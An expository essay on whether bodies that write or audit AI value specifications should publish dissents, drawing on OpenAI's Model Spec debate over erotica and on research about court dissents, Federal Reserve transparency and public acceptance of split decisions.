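# Published Dissents in Bodies That Set or Audit AI Values

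## What a published dissent is

A published dissent is a public statement in which one or more members of a deciding body explain why they think its decision is wrong. Judges in many countries write them, and so do members of some regulatory agencies and commissions. AI companies now have similar bodies. Some write or approve the documents that set out how a model should behave, and others judge whether a company keeps its promises. Their members also disagree. Whether they should publish their disagreements is an open question, and most of the evidence on it comes from courts.

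### A disputed line about erotica

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should respond to requests. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told the models to follow instructions from users and developers except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a safer answer. Erotica is one of the disputed entries in these categories. OpenAI told its models not to produce it in the first draft, *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024). *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on a later version, lists erotica and gore as sensitive content that a model may produce only in specific circumstances.

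Many people would set different limits from those in OpenAI's Model Spec. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked sample answers to sensitive requests, and a model ranked the same answers according to the Spec. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Participants supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI postponed that change.

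In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The same month, OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced a group of outside researchers who would advise the company on healthy uses of its products. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the advisers unanimously opposed the plan at a briefing in January 2026, arguing that AI-written erotica could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would get around the age check. OpenAI delayed the feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). It still had no launch date in September, when Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo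 para adultos* (2026) was published.

Suppose a panel of eight had voted six to two to keep the restriction on erotica. If the panel published only its decision, readers would learn that the restriction stays, but not whether the members found the question easy or what might change their minds.

If the panel also publishes the vote, readers learn that it split, but not what the two dissenters wanted. They might have wanted to let adults have erotica, as the survey participants did, or to remove the existing exceptions as well.

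When a dissent gives the minority's reasons, readers can check them. Suppose the two members wrote that adults can decide for themselves and that an age check will keep minors out. The Decoder described OpenAI's age detection as error-prone, which weakens the minority's case for now. A much better detector would strengthen it but would not address emotional dependence, so readers could see that this part of the majority's case would still stand.

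### Terms

A *value specification* is a document that states how an AI model should behave and which values it should weigh. Examples include OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. A *value-setting body* is a group that writes, amends or approves such a document, or advises on its content. The term covers OpenAI's expert council. It also covers the staff from several departments who approve the final changes to the Model Spec, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). An *audit body* judges whether a company or a model meets stated values or safety commitments.

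A member who dissents thinks the result is wrong, while one who *concurs* accepts the result but gives different reasons for it. On the imaginary panel, a member who would keep the restriction only because of emotional dependence, and thought the worry about minors was overblown, would write a concurrence. The European Court of Human Rights calls both kinds "separate opinions". A *minority report* is a dissent by several members of a commission, panel or assembly, issued with the main report. In an *anonymous minority view*, the body publishes the minority's reasons but withholds their names.

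Arguments about dissent usually turn into arguments about legitimacy, a word that covers at least two things. *Diffuse support* is general trust in an institution that lasts through decisions a person dislikes. Political scientists often describe it as a reservoir that a court draws on when it rules against public opinion, and surveys of legitimacy usually measure it. *Acceptance* is a person's willingness to treat a particular decision as acceptable. A ChatGPT user might find the erotica rule patronising and still trust the people who wrote it, or agree with the rule and not trust them at all. *Compliance* is separate and means that the party bound by a decision carries it out, which people often do without accepting the decision.

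The objections to adult mode were not a published dissent in this sense. The council members agreed with one another, and their disagreement with the company reached the public through a leak to a newspaper. The public learns from a leak only what the source and the editor choose to pass on, and here the headline included one adviser's phrase, "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI released the survey participants' written reasons as a dataset, so, oddly, the reasoning of a thousand strangers is easier to consult than that of the company's chosen experts.

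Resignations are harder to interpret than dissents. In 1940 every justice of Norway's Supreme Court resigned because the head of the German occupation government would not let the courts review its regulations (Schei, *Supreme Court of Norway at the Bicentennial*). That was clearly a protest, but John Jay, the first Chief Justice of the United States, resigned to become Governor of New York. Without stated reasons, an outsider may not be able to tell a protest from a career move, and either way the member gives up the next vote. A staff complaint is different because the person complaining may have no vote. Any OpenAI employee can comment on the Model Spec or propose a change, but that is advice to colleagues, and the public need never see it.

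### Three publication regimes

The Court of Justice of the European Union publishes no dissents. Azizi (2011) wrote about the rule in *Unveiling the EU Courts' Internal Decision-Making Process* after 16 years as an EU judge. The Court's statute makes deliberations secret, the judges swear to keep them secret, and outsiders do not even learn how many judges supported a judgment. According to Diritti Comparati's *Opinion 2/13 of the CJEU*, the Court's founders modeled it on the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, and French judges have never had the right to publish dissents.

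Azizi defends the rule more as protection for judges' jobs than as tradition. EU judges serve terms of only six years, and the member state governments that appoint and can reappoint them also appear as parties before the Court. A government that cannot see how a judge voted cannot reward or punish the vote. This seems a good argument, but its strength depends on the terms of appointment. It is much weaker for a judge who serves one long term and then retires, but it would be strong for an adviser whose seat on a panel an AI company could decline to renew.

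*Reason and Authority in the European Court of Justice* (Perju, 2009) argues that secrecy weakens a court's reasoning. When every judge on the panel must accept a single text, the text tends to leave out whatever they could not agree on. Perju's example is *Chacón Navas*, a 2006 case about discrimination against disabled workers. The Court adopted a medical definition of disability, which looks to the person's impairment. It did not mention the rival social definition, which looks to the barriers that society puts in the person's way, although the EU's political institutions had already endorsed that definition and a dissenting judge would almost certainly have raised it.

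The Court's Advocates General partly substitute for dissenting judges by publishing reasoned opinions on cases, though they take no part in the judges' deliberations. Azizi thinks they make the need for dissents less pressing. Parltrack's *5 Amendments of Morten Messerschmidt related to 2011/0901(COD)* includes a proposal in the European Parliament to let judges publish dissents in cases on fundamental questions of EU law, but the Court's ban on them remained. Perju found no other international court with such a ban.

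A body can also publish the minority's reasons without names. The Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions by Facebook's owner Meta, does this with its minority views. This arrangement responds to Azizi's worry about reappointment, because outsiders get the arguments but nobody can hold a vote against a particular member. The protection must be weaker in smaller bodies, since on a panel of five, readers who know the members' earlier writings can probably guess who dissented.

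Under the third regime, members sign their opinions. The US Supreme Court began this way because it followed the English practice of *seriatim* opinions, in which each judge delivers a separate opinion on the case. Readers sometimes struggled to work out what the court had decided. Urofsky (2012), in *Mr. Justice Brandeis and the Art of Judicial Dissent*, credits Oliver Ellsworth, who became Chief Justice in 1796, with changing the practice. Ellsworth brought from Connecticut the habit of delivering one short opinion for the court, with an occasional dissent. John Marshall, Chief Justice from 1801, made the habit a firm norm. Under Marshall, the draft went to all the judges, and any reasoning that one of them disapproved of had to change until all could approve it.

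Marshall had practical reasons for wanting a single opinion, because the court was weak. It sat in a basement under the Senate chamber because the Capitol's architect had forgotten to give it a room, five members had resigned in its first decade, and President Thomas Jefferson was hostile to it. Marshall believed that the public would respect and obey the court if it spoke with one voice. Jefferson objected that separate opinions had shown whether the judges were divided, and so how much weight a precedent deserved. He called the single opinion "convenient for the lazy, the modest & the incompetent", since a judge could join it without working out a view.

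From 1801 to 1940, US Supreme Court justices decided about 90% of cases unanimously, according to Ulman's *A Crisis of Consensus* (2025), but they actually agreed less often than that. Marshall wrote in 1827 that his custom was to "acquiesce silently" when he differed from the court, and later justices described doing the same. When a body discourages dissent, a high rate of unanimity is therefore poor evidence of what its members think. The norm against dissent collapsed in 1941. Ulman lists several possible causes, including a new Chief Justice, Harlan Fiske Stone, who did not think it was a Chief Justice's job to talk colleagues out of dissenting. The court now issues a majority opinion, and each justice decides whether to write separately.

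In Norway, the pressure to publish came from outside the court. The Supreme Court fought proposals in parliament to make individual justices' opinions public for more than four decades before it began publishing them in 1863. According to Bentsen's *Dissent, Legitimacy, and Public Support for Court Decisions* (2019), the court feared for its reputation, a fear much like Marshall's. Norwegians today have high trust in their legal system, so publication evidently did not ruin that trust, though it might have been higher if the opinions had stayed private.

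About one in five of the Norwegian court's decisions now includes a dissent. The share reached 29% in 1999, and Bentsen attributes the rise in that decade mainly to a 1995 reform that let the court choose nearly all of its criminal cases. The court then chose cases that were likely to develop the law, and good lawyers disagree about such cases. A rising dissent rate may therefore reflect harder cases rather than worse relations among the judges. The court's routine also allows for dissent. In the committee that screens appeals, three justices circulate a draft until they all agree. If they cannot agree, the case waits until the dissenting justice has written an opinion. Schei, a former Chief Justice, says the committee handles about 2,350 cases a year and aims to finish each within a month.

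Other countries have moved the same way, some slowly. Judges on Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gained the right to publish dissents in 1970, almost twenty years after the court was established. Now 21 EU member states allow published dissents in at least some courts.

### Claims for and against

Both sides in this debate make empirical claims, so evidence can count for or against them. Several of these claims could be true together. For example, a dissent might make people less willing to accept a decision but more willing to trust the body that made it.

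- Does a dissent make the process look fairer? Bentsen sets out the reasoning: people who see signs of debate may conclude that both sides got a hearing, and this should matter most to those who lost.
- Does it flag errors? A dissenter has seen the same file as the majority and can point a higher body to the weak step in the decision.
- Does it keep arguments available for later? Urofsky holds that dissents open a dialogue about what a rule means, one that can run for decades, and also grants that many dissents are wrong. What matters is how often later decision-makers take one up.
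- Does it weaken the decision's authority? The American judge Learned Hand thought so, because people who learn that the best-qualified judges are uncertain "feel free, unless especially docile, to ignore" the answer. Ulman shares the concern but notes that unanimity can itself look undemocratic.
- Does it make members less candid with one another? Azizi expects judges whose votes are public to feel pressure from their home governments and from public opinion. Jefferson expected the reverse problem, that judges who never sign anything will not bother to form a view.
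- Does it reduce compliance? Naurin, in *The dilemma of dissent*, argues that courts will find it harder to get the public to comply with their decisions if they do not speak with one voice.

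## Why members dissent or stay silent, and what publication does to discussion

Members of courts and committees often join decisions they disagree with, as John Marshall habitually did. Researchers have since tried to measure how common this is and explain why it happens.

### The costs and benefits of dissenting

*Why (and When) Judges Dissent* (Epstein, Landes and Posner, 2011) assumes that a judge dissents only when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Posner, then a federal appeals judge, had earlier coined the term *dissent aversion* for a judge's tendency to join a decision they disagree with to avoid the drawbacks of dissenting. The study covers only US federal judges, who have life tenure, so Azizi's worry about reappointment does not apply to them.

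One deterrent to dissenting is the effort it takes. Judges must write the majority opinions assigned to them, but dissents are optional, and writing one takes hours from other cases or free time. Those hours are harder to spare on a busier court.

Dissenting can also strain relations with colleagues. The majority's author often revises the opinion to answer the dissent, and may resent the extra work and the criticism. A resentful colleague may be harder to persuade the next time the dissenter needs votes. The strain is probably greater on small courts, where the same judges keep sitting together.

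In return, a dissenter may influence the law. The influence is usually slight, since later courts rarely cite dissents, but an appeals judge can also hope that a dissent will lead the Supreme Court to review the case. From 1986 to 1993 the Court agreed to hear 9.0% of the appeals-court cases that had a dissent and 1.7% of those that did not. Some of that gap probably exists because important cases attract both dissents and review.

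The last benefit is self-expression, which matters much more to some judges than to others. Donald (2019), in *Judicial Independence, Collegiality, and the Problem of Dissent in Multi-Member Courts*, quotes Justice William Douglas, who said that only dissent made an appeals judge's life tolerable. Justice Pierce Butler thought dissents often did harm. He cast the only vote against forced sterilization in *Buck v. Bell* (1927), but the published record noted his dissent in a single sentence without giving his reasons, so scholars still have to guess at them.

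The model implies that dissents should be rarer where judges are busier and more common where a court has more judges or a wider spread of political views. All three patterns appear in data from the 12 regional appeals courts for 1990 to 2006. A 10% heavier caseload was associated with a dissent rate about 7% lower, and having 10% more judges was associated with a rate about 6.5% higher.

The evidence that workload discourages dissent is stronger than the evidence that judges hold back to avoid straining relations with colleagues. When Congress split the Fifth Circuit, an appeals court with 25 judges, into two courts in the early 1980s, its dissent rate fell from 3.6% to 1.7%. Epstein and colleagues separated the effects of caseload and court size statistically, and found that the rise in caseload explained the fall while the number of judges explained none of it. Judges on a smaller court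 might take more care to stay on good terms, but ten of the 25 judges had arrived only in 1980, so for most of the earlier period the court was hardly bigger than the 13-judge court that followed. The Supreme Court also fits the strained-relations explanation poorly. Its nine justices sit together in every case and dissent often, and the periods when they got on badly do not match the periods when they dissented most.

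### What a low dissent rate hides

At least one justice dissented in 62% of Supreme Court cases between 1952 and 2008. In the federal appeals courts, the dissent rate was 2.6%, but that figure includes many routine cases. In a sample of published appeals opinions, which are a fairer comparison, the rate was 7.8%, about an eighth of the Supreme Court's.

Part of the explanation is simply that nine people are more likely to disagree than three, the usual size of an appeals panel. Epstein and colleagues work out how much this matters. Let *p* be the chance that any one judge favors the party bringing the appeal, *n* the number of judges, and *d* the willingness to dissent, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). The chance of at least one dissent is then

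*d* × [1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ]

The part in square brackets is the chance that the judges do not all agree. If *p* is 0.7, it is 0.63 for three judges and 0.96 for nine. So going from three judges to nine can raise the dissent rate by about half, but the actual difference is far larger.

The rest of the difference in dissent rates has to come from *d*, the willingness to dissent, or from harder cases at the Supreme Court. With *p* at 0.7 for both courts, the observed rates imply a *d* of about 0.12 on the appeals courts and 0.65 on the Supreme Court. If appeals cases are much easier, with *p* at 0.9, and Supreme Court cases are evenly balanced, with *p* at 0.5, the gap narrows to 0.29 against 0.62. On either assumption, most appeals judges who disagree do not dissent.

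A worked example in the same study shows how so much disagreement can go unpublished. A hypothetical appeals court has five Republican and seven Democratic appointees, and appointees of different parties disagree 40% of the time. A judge outnumbered two to one by the other party's appointees dissents in a quarter of the cases where the two sides disagree. A judge therefore disagrees in nearly a third of all cases, but only 7.8% of cases have a dissent. The inputs are not outlandish, but Epstein and colleagues chose them, so the match with the real rate proves little.

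Votes can also be a misleading guide to members' preferences. If nobody on a court of ten Republican and two Democratic appointees ever dissented, a Democratic appointee who preferred the conservative outcome in 30% of cases would vote for it in 63%.

Where records of a body's private discussions survive, researchers can compare the disagreement in them with the published dissents. According to research that Meade (2005) cites, 40% of US Supreme Court cases in the late 1800s drew a dissenting vote in the justices' private conference, but 9% drew one in the published decision. Meade found something similar on the Federal Open Market Committee, the Federal Reserve body that sets US interest rates. While Alan Greenspan was Chair, members formally dissented at a rate of about 7.5%, but in discussion they disagreed about the interest rate roughly 30% of the time.

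In *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2026) used transcripts from 1966 to 1990 to record the interest rate that each participant wanted at 268 meetings. The committee's decision moved almost one for one with the Chair's preference and much less with anyone else's. Members who wanted a very different rate from the one chosen were only slightly more likely to dissent. The identity of the Chair predicted dissents better than the distance between members' preferred rates.

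Members who dissented also had less influence on later decisions, and their influence fell further with each dissent. Howes and colleagues interpret this as punishment. It is more direct evidence of a social penalty than anything in the court data. But the pattern could also arise without punishment, because a member whose views are drifting away from the committee's will both dissent more and have less influence.

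### Dissents that never reach print

The threat of a dissent can change a decision even if no dissent is published. Suppose one judge on a panel of three cares a great deal about a case and the other two lean mildly the other way. The first judge can credibly threaten to write a dissent, because a judge who cares that much will do the work. One of the others may then decide that the disagreement is not worth the trouble and switch votes, perhaps hoping for a similar favor later. That leaves the third judge with little reason to hold out alone. Or the majority can keep its result but narrow the grounds or soften the language until the first judge is willing to sign.

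On the imaginary erotica panel from the previous section, the two members who wanted to lift the restriction might agree to drop their dissent in return for a promise to review the rule once age checks improve. The panel would then publish an eight-to-nothing decision containing a clause that six of its members had not wanted.

Supreme Court justices commonly change sides between the first vote and publication. Research that Epstein and colleagues cite found that at least one justice did so in 36.6% of cases from the 1969 to 1985 terms. Most of those who switched joined the majority. Justice Byron White moved from the minority to the majority 22.5% of the time and in the other direction only 3.3% of the time. These figures don't show whether the justices who switched were persuaded, gave up, or got the changes they wanted to the opinion.

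Epstein and colleagues conclude from the bargaining account that published dissents are usually mistakes. They reason that a judge who could show that the majority had distorted the facts or the law would have won concessions beforehand, so the dissents that reach print tend to be the weaker ones. This seems too strong, because it assumes that majorities back down when a colleague has a good argument, and they also say that judges divided by ideology rarely persuade each other with arguments. A dissent about values can be well argued and still persuade nobody. Still, published dissents are a skewed sample of the objections members raise.

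A right to dissent can therefore also matter on a court where hardly anyone uses it, because judges can threaten to use it. Judges on the EU's Court of Justice can argue with their colleagues in private, but they can't threaten to dissent publicly.

### Effects on the majority's reasoning

Majority opinions are longer when there is a dissent. In the appeals courts they averaged 4,733 words with a dissent and 3,354 without, a difference of 41%. (The study's introduction gives a figure of about 20%, which fits its Supreme Court numbers better.) Difficult cases produce both long opinions and dissents, so Epstein and colleagues adjusted for whether the panel reversed the lower court, the type of case, the court and its workload. After those adjustments, a dissent was still associated with nearly 1,400 extra words in the majority opinion.

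Many of those words are probably replies. In Supreme Court cases with oral argument, a majority opinion facing one dissent was about 1,000 words longer if it mentioned the dissent, but not reliably longer if it didn't. Concurring opinions had no detectable effect on length. A majority seems to feel obliged to answer a colleague who disputes its result, but not one who reaches the same result for different reasons.

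Whether the reasoning gets better is harder to establish. Justice Antonin Scalia argued that it does, because the prospect of a dissent keeps the majority's author from being lazy. He thought that a disproportionate share of the Court's worst-reasoned opinions were unanimous, which fits Perju's example of the EU disability case. But unanimous cases are often less important, and judges may take less care over them for that reason alone. Word counts don't settle the question either, because an author may add words to repair a weak argument or to insult the dissent.

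### What happened when the Fed published its discussions

The best evidence on Azizi's worry about candor comes from an accident at the Federal Reserve. From the 1970s, staff taped the rate-setting committee's meetings to help them write the minutes. Members correctly believed that staff later erased the tapes, but most didn't learn that staff had kept typed transcripts until October 1993, when Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to release the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to new meetings. Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

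Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought the discussion was private with what they said once they knew it was not. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, studied 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997 and found that members disagreed aloud with Greenspan's proposals less often once they knew. This was true of opinions on both the current interest rate and the "bias", the committee's indication of where rates might go next.

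*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026), a later study, covers a longer period, 1970 to 2008. It found that voiced disagreement fell by about 10 percentage points from a starting level of 29% among the Fed's governors, who work in Washington, and by about 4 points among the presidents of the regional Reserve Banks.

A before-and-after comparison could mislead because the economy also changed, and members may have had less to argue about in the later 1990s. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) therefore compares newer and more experienced members at the same meetings. Both groups face the same economy, but publicity should affect newer members more because they have more of a reputation still to make. The main analysis follows the 19 members who were serving when the news broke, from four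 years before to four years after.

Economists predict two opposing effects. Members whom outsiders can judge may prepare better, which Hansen and colleagues call *discipline*, but may also avoid standing out, which is *conformity*. The structure of the meetings helps to distinguish the two. Extra preparation should show when members give their prepared accounts of the economy, and reluctance to disagree should show afterwards, when they respond to the policy Greenspan proposes.

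The table shows how much newcomers' behavior changed after 1993, relative to colleagues with 20 more years at the Fed, as a percentage of the earlier average.

| Measure | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers mentioned | +48% | +78% |
| Separate statements | no clear change | −34% |
| Questions asked | no clear change | −52% |
| Estimated chance of voicing no dissent | not measured | +3.5% |

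Both effects appear. Newcomers brought more data and raised a wider range of topics in the first discussion. In the second, they asked far fewer questions, kept to a narrower range of topics and mostly gave their views in a few long statements. The drop in questions is a loss for a committee, because bad assumptions often come to light through questions.

The evidence that newcomers disagreed less is weaker than the evidence that they talked differently. The 3.5% figure comes from software that estimated dissent from the topics a member talked about. When Hansen and colleagues made the same comparison using disagreements that a human reader had recorded, they found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

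To see which effect was larger, they measured how far a member's topics turned up later in what colleagues said. Newcomers became more influential on this measure, including with Greenspan, and Hansen and colleagues conclude that discipline mattered at least as much as conformity. But when the measure compares one meeting's policy discussion with the next one's, a newcomer who sticks to the topics everyone else is discussing will look influential, because those topics are likely to come up again. The comparison within a single meeting is less prone to this problem and shows smaller gains, mostly between 2% and 8%.

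Iaryczower and colleagues tried to measure the quality of the advice by building a statistical model of what each member knew and wanted, then using it to estimate how often members recommended the right policy. Publicity made members more accurate in recessions and less accurate in booms, with a net gain overall. They favor the explanation that members who wanted to look competent and unbiased held back their personal leanings toward high or low rates. If so, some of the lost disagreement had little value. Their estimates of which policy was right also come from the model, so the accuracy result is weaker evidence than the drop in disagreement.

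One of their findings supports Azizi. After 1993, Reserve Bank presidents paid more attention to unemployment in their own regions. As regional unemployment went from 3 percentage points below the national rate to about 3 points above it, the typical president went from wanting an interest rate 0.14 points above the committee's choice to wanting one 0.14 points below it. Before 1993 there was no clear relationship. The presidents, who answer to a constituency, seem to have catered to it more once it could read what they said.

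### Publishing reasons without publishing the discussion

Formal dissents at the Fed were already public before 1993, so this doesn't show that publishing dissents silences people. The change affected everything else members said, including their questions, their half-formed ideas and the arguments they tried out and dropped. Greenspan was worried about those remarks. A dissenting opinion is a finished text, and its author decides what goes into it. A body can publish the dissent and keep the discussion private, as the US Supreme Court does.

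The Fed had an arrangement of that kind before 1993, and its members argued openly in the room and then mostly voted together. Privacy protected the discussion but did not make members more willing to dissent, because the Chair still dominated and dissenters still lost influence. This outcome is not inevitable. Meade reports that members of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee dissented in about 17% of votes in the years after mid-1998, more than twice the Fed's rate under Greenspan.

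Publishing the whole discussion may also move the real argument out of the meeting. Fed governors almost stopped dissenting after the change, according to Calomiris (2020). They cast 208 dissents between 1957 and 2013, but only 4 of the committee's 76 from 1994 on. Calomiris thinks members now settle embarrassing disagreements before the meeting. Greenspan did visit governors one at a time in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Such private talks probably do not explain the change in newcomers' behavior, however, because Hansen and colleagues got stronger results when they left out the governors and looked mainly at the Reserve Bank presidents, who worked in other cities.

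### Appointing someone to disagree

If members keep quiet because they fear the consequences of dissenting, one remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate, as many organizations do, to argue against the group's preferred option whatever they privately think. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups that had an assigned devil's advocate with groups where one member sincerely disagreed. The groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions. People facing a devil's advocate tended to think of further reasons for the view they already held.

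One plausible reason is that a person playing a role cannot be persuaded and does not need to be, so the others can listen to the objection and move on. The experiments involved short discussions among people with no shared history, and a panel that meets for years might take the role more seriously or learn to ignore it. Even so, the experiments are a reason to doubt a rule requiring a dissent with every decision. When all the members agreed, someone would have to invent an objection, and readers could not easily tell invented objections from real ones.

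The court data suggest making sincere dissent less work instead. A Supreme Court justice writes 8 to 10 majority opinions a year, compared with an average of 54 for an appeals judge, and has more law clerks to help. If a panel's members have other jobs and no staff to help them draft, the panel is likely to look more unanimous than it is.

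## Whether people accept and obey a divided decision

Most people outside a deciding body never read its opinions and hear only the result and perhaps the vote. When the US Supreme Court took up racial segregation in public schools in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the justices were deeply divided. Earl Warren, who became Chief Justice in 1953, feared that any dissent would feed public resistance, so he negotiated until all nine justices would sign one opinion striking down school segregation.

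Some researchers have since tested this fear by asking survey participants whether they would accept split decisions, and others by checking whether governments carried them out. The surveys offer little support for Warren's view, but the compliance data offer more.

### Two predictions about the losing side

Naurin asks whether a worker who loses a discrimination case would accept the loss more readily from a unanimous court or a divided one. In this hypothetical case, the worker retires, learns that colleagues of the other sex earned far more for the same job, and sues, but the court rules that the lawsuit came too late. In one version the judges are unanimous. In the other, four of the nine side with the worker, and one of them attacks the majority in open court.

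Naurin expects the split to raise doubts. On this account, judges have authority because people believe the law dictates their decisions. The political scientist Martin Shapiro described this as a story judges tell every loser, that they lost because the law required it and not because the judges chose it. If four judges read the same law and reached the opposite result, the loser may well suspect that the outcome depended on which judges heard the case.

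Bentsen sets out a rival account, in which a dissent makes the process look fairer. It draws on procedural justice research, which finds that people judge a decision partly by how the decision-makers reached it. On this account, the retired worker may be angry about the split decision but has little reason to complain that nobody listened.

If a split makes a decision look like a matter of preference, acceptance should fall among everyone. If the split shows the losers that their view was considered, acceptance should rise among them and barely change among the winners, who would have accepted the decision anyway. Both effects could occur at once, and a survey would then measure only the net effect.

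Naurin applies the first account to any committee or board whose authority rests on expertise. The account seems to fit some AI bodies better than others. An audit body that rules on whether a company kept a commitment applies a standard, much as a court does, and a split decision casts doubt on its reading of that standard. A body that sets values has less of this kind of authority to lose, because few people can think that a rule like the one on erotica in OpenAI's Model Spec follows from law or expertise alone.

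### The first experiments

For a long time, political scientists mostly assumed that dissent hurt courts rather than testing whether it did. *Public Perceptions of Judicial Unanimity and Dissent* (Salamone 2011) describes one early test, in which Thomas Marshall compared opinion polls from before and after 18 Supreme Court decisions. Unanimity made no detectable difference, but only two of the 18 decisions were unanimous.

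Gibson, Caldeira and Spence (2005), in *Why do people accept public policies they oppose?*, ran an experiment on a representative national sample of Americans. Participants said what should happen to the disputed Florida ballots from the 2000 presidential election, then read about a decision to do the opposite of what they wanted. Some read that the decision was nearly unanimous, and others that the decision-makers had split along party lines.

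A party-line split is about the least flattering kind, since it suggests that the members were voting for their own side. Even so, it made little difference to whether people would go along with the decision. Critics replied that the 2000 election was too recent. People who were still angry about *Bush v. Gore*, the ruling that settled it, had probably made up their minds, and a description of a vote was unlikely to change them. The objection seems fair, so the result is better evidence about heated disputes than about ordinary ones.

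The critics, James Zink, James Spriggs and John Scott, published their own experiment in 2009. Political science undergraduates at the University of California, Davis, read mock newspaper articles about invented Supreme Court rulings on abortion, school prayer and bankruptcy. The researchers randomly varied whether each ruling was liberal or conservative, whether it was unanimous or divided, and whether it followed or overturned precedent. Students supported unanimous rulings more than divided ones on all three topics.

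This is the best experimental support for Warren's view, but later researchers disagree about what it showed. According to Salamone, unanimity helped only among students who already favored the outcome. Bentsen's *Dissent, Legitimacy, and Public Support for Court Decisions* reports that it also helped among those who disagreed. The difference matters because Warren was worried about opponents, and a court that expects resistance gains little from more enthusiastic supporters.

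Salamone also objects that varying precedent in the same articles makes the result hard to interpret. That seems a minor problem, since the researchers assigned precedent at random and its effect should average out between the unanimous and divided articles. The choice of participants is a bigger problem, because political science students know more about courts than most people and may care more about how judges vote.

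### Narrow splits and lone dissenters

Salamone surveyed 600 people from a nationally representative American sample and separated 8–1 decisions from 5–4 ones, which earlier experiments had grouped together. The distinction matters because Warren wanted no dissent at all, while commentators who complain about a divided Supreme Court usually mean 5–4 rulings.

Participants first gave their own opinions on a range of issues. They then read one-sentence reports of invented rulings on same-sex unions, on whether employers may read text messages on company phones, and on whether people in contract disputes must try mediation or arbitration before suing. Only some of the reports gave the vote. Participants said whether they agreed with each ruling. Those who disagreed said whether they accepted it as the final word or wanted someone to challenge it.

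The vote did not reliably change whether people agreed with a ruling. Nearly everyone who had wanted the outcome accepted it, and the vote made no clear difference to their acceptance. Acceptance changed only among people who had wanted the opposite outcome. The table shows what percentage of them accepted each ruling.

| Ruling on | No vote given | 9–0 | 8–1 | 5–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex unions | 28% | 30% | 25% | 30% |
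| Privacy on company phones | 32% | 41% | 45% | 46% |
| Contract disputes | 29% | 46% | 46% | 38% |

Each of these groups had only 57 to 80 people, so a gap had to reach about 16 percentage points to be statistically significant. Only the 9–0 and 8–1 votes in the contract case produced gaps that large. On a dull question, people seem willing to defer to judges who nearly all agree, and one dissent does not seem to reduce that deference.

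Only the privacy ruling supports the idea that losers like to see their side represented, and only after a statistical adjustment. The randomly assigned groups happened to differ somewhat in makeup, so Salamone matched people who saw a vote with similar people who did not. After matching, an 8–1 or 5–4 vote raised opponents' acceptance by 30 points and a unanimous vote raised it by 6. Before matching, the increases were about 14 points for either split and 9 for unanimity.

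This result calls for caution because an adjustment doubled the effect even though the experiment was randomized, and because Salamone tested 36 differences in this survey. Four were significant after matching, but about two would look significant by chance alone.

Salamone interprets the results to mean that a split increases acceptance of decisions on moderately important issues, slightly reduces it or has no effect on minor ones, and cannot change it on issues where people have already made up their minds. About seven in ten participants held strong views on same-sex unions, compared with half on phone privacy and a quarter on contract disputes. This interpretation is plausible, but the study used only one topic at each level of importance, so it is hard to know whether importance or some other difference between the topics explains the results.

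### The Norwegian experiment

Bentsen tested the same idea in Norway in late 2016 on 1,085 people. A survey panel had recruited them at random from the national population registry. They read about three invented Supreme Court rulings. One decided whether children of illegal immigrants could stay in Norway if the state deported their parents, one concerned employers reading messages on company phones, and one decided whether quarreling neighbors had to try mediation before going to court. Each report described the decision as unanimous, described it as split three judges to two, or left out the vote. Participants rated how acceptable the decision would be.

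Reporting a 3–2 split raised acceptance of the asylum ruling by 9% compared with giving no information. It raised acceptance of the other two rulings by about 4%, which was not statistically significant. Reporting a unanimous decision raised acceptance of the asylum and neighbor rulings by 5% each, but neither increase was significant.

This is fairly good evidence that a split vote does not greatly reduce public acceptance of a well-trusted court's rulings. It is weaker evidence that a split helps. Bentsen compared each kind of vote with the no-information group, but did not compare split rulings directly with unanimous ones, which is the choice a judge faces when deciding whether to dissent on a court that publishes its votes. For the asylum ruling, the two increases were 9% and 5%. With roughly 360 people in each group, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

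Reporting the vote may also increase acceptance, whatever the split. In Salamone's table, opponents who saw no vote were the least accepting group for two of the three rulings. Perhaps knowing how many judges were on each side helps readers picture people weighing the case.

Both Bentsen and Salamone attribute their positive results to procedural fairness, but they inferred this from the pattern of acceptance and did not ask participants whether the process seemed fair. The Norwegian results fit this explanation poorly. If a divided decision reassures losers that someone spoke for them, it should increase acceptance mainly among losers, but Bentsen found no detectable difference between people who had wanted the asylum outcome and people who had opposed it. Bentsen suggests, among other explanations, that Norwegians knew the country was polarized on asylum and expected the judges to be polarized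 too. In that case, a unanimous court might have seemed out of touch or appeared to be hiding something.

The two surveys also differ on which issues a split matters for. Both included almost the same question about company phones, but the effect Salamone found among American opponents did not clearly reappear in Norway. Bentsen's one significant effect was on asylum, the most heated of the three topics, where Salamone's account predicts none. Bentsen points out that asylum may be a less entrenched issue in Norway than gay marriage or abortion is in the United States. The difference may also be due to chance, since few of the effects in either survey were significant.

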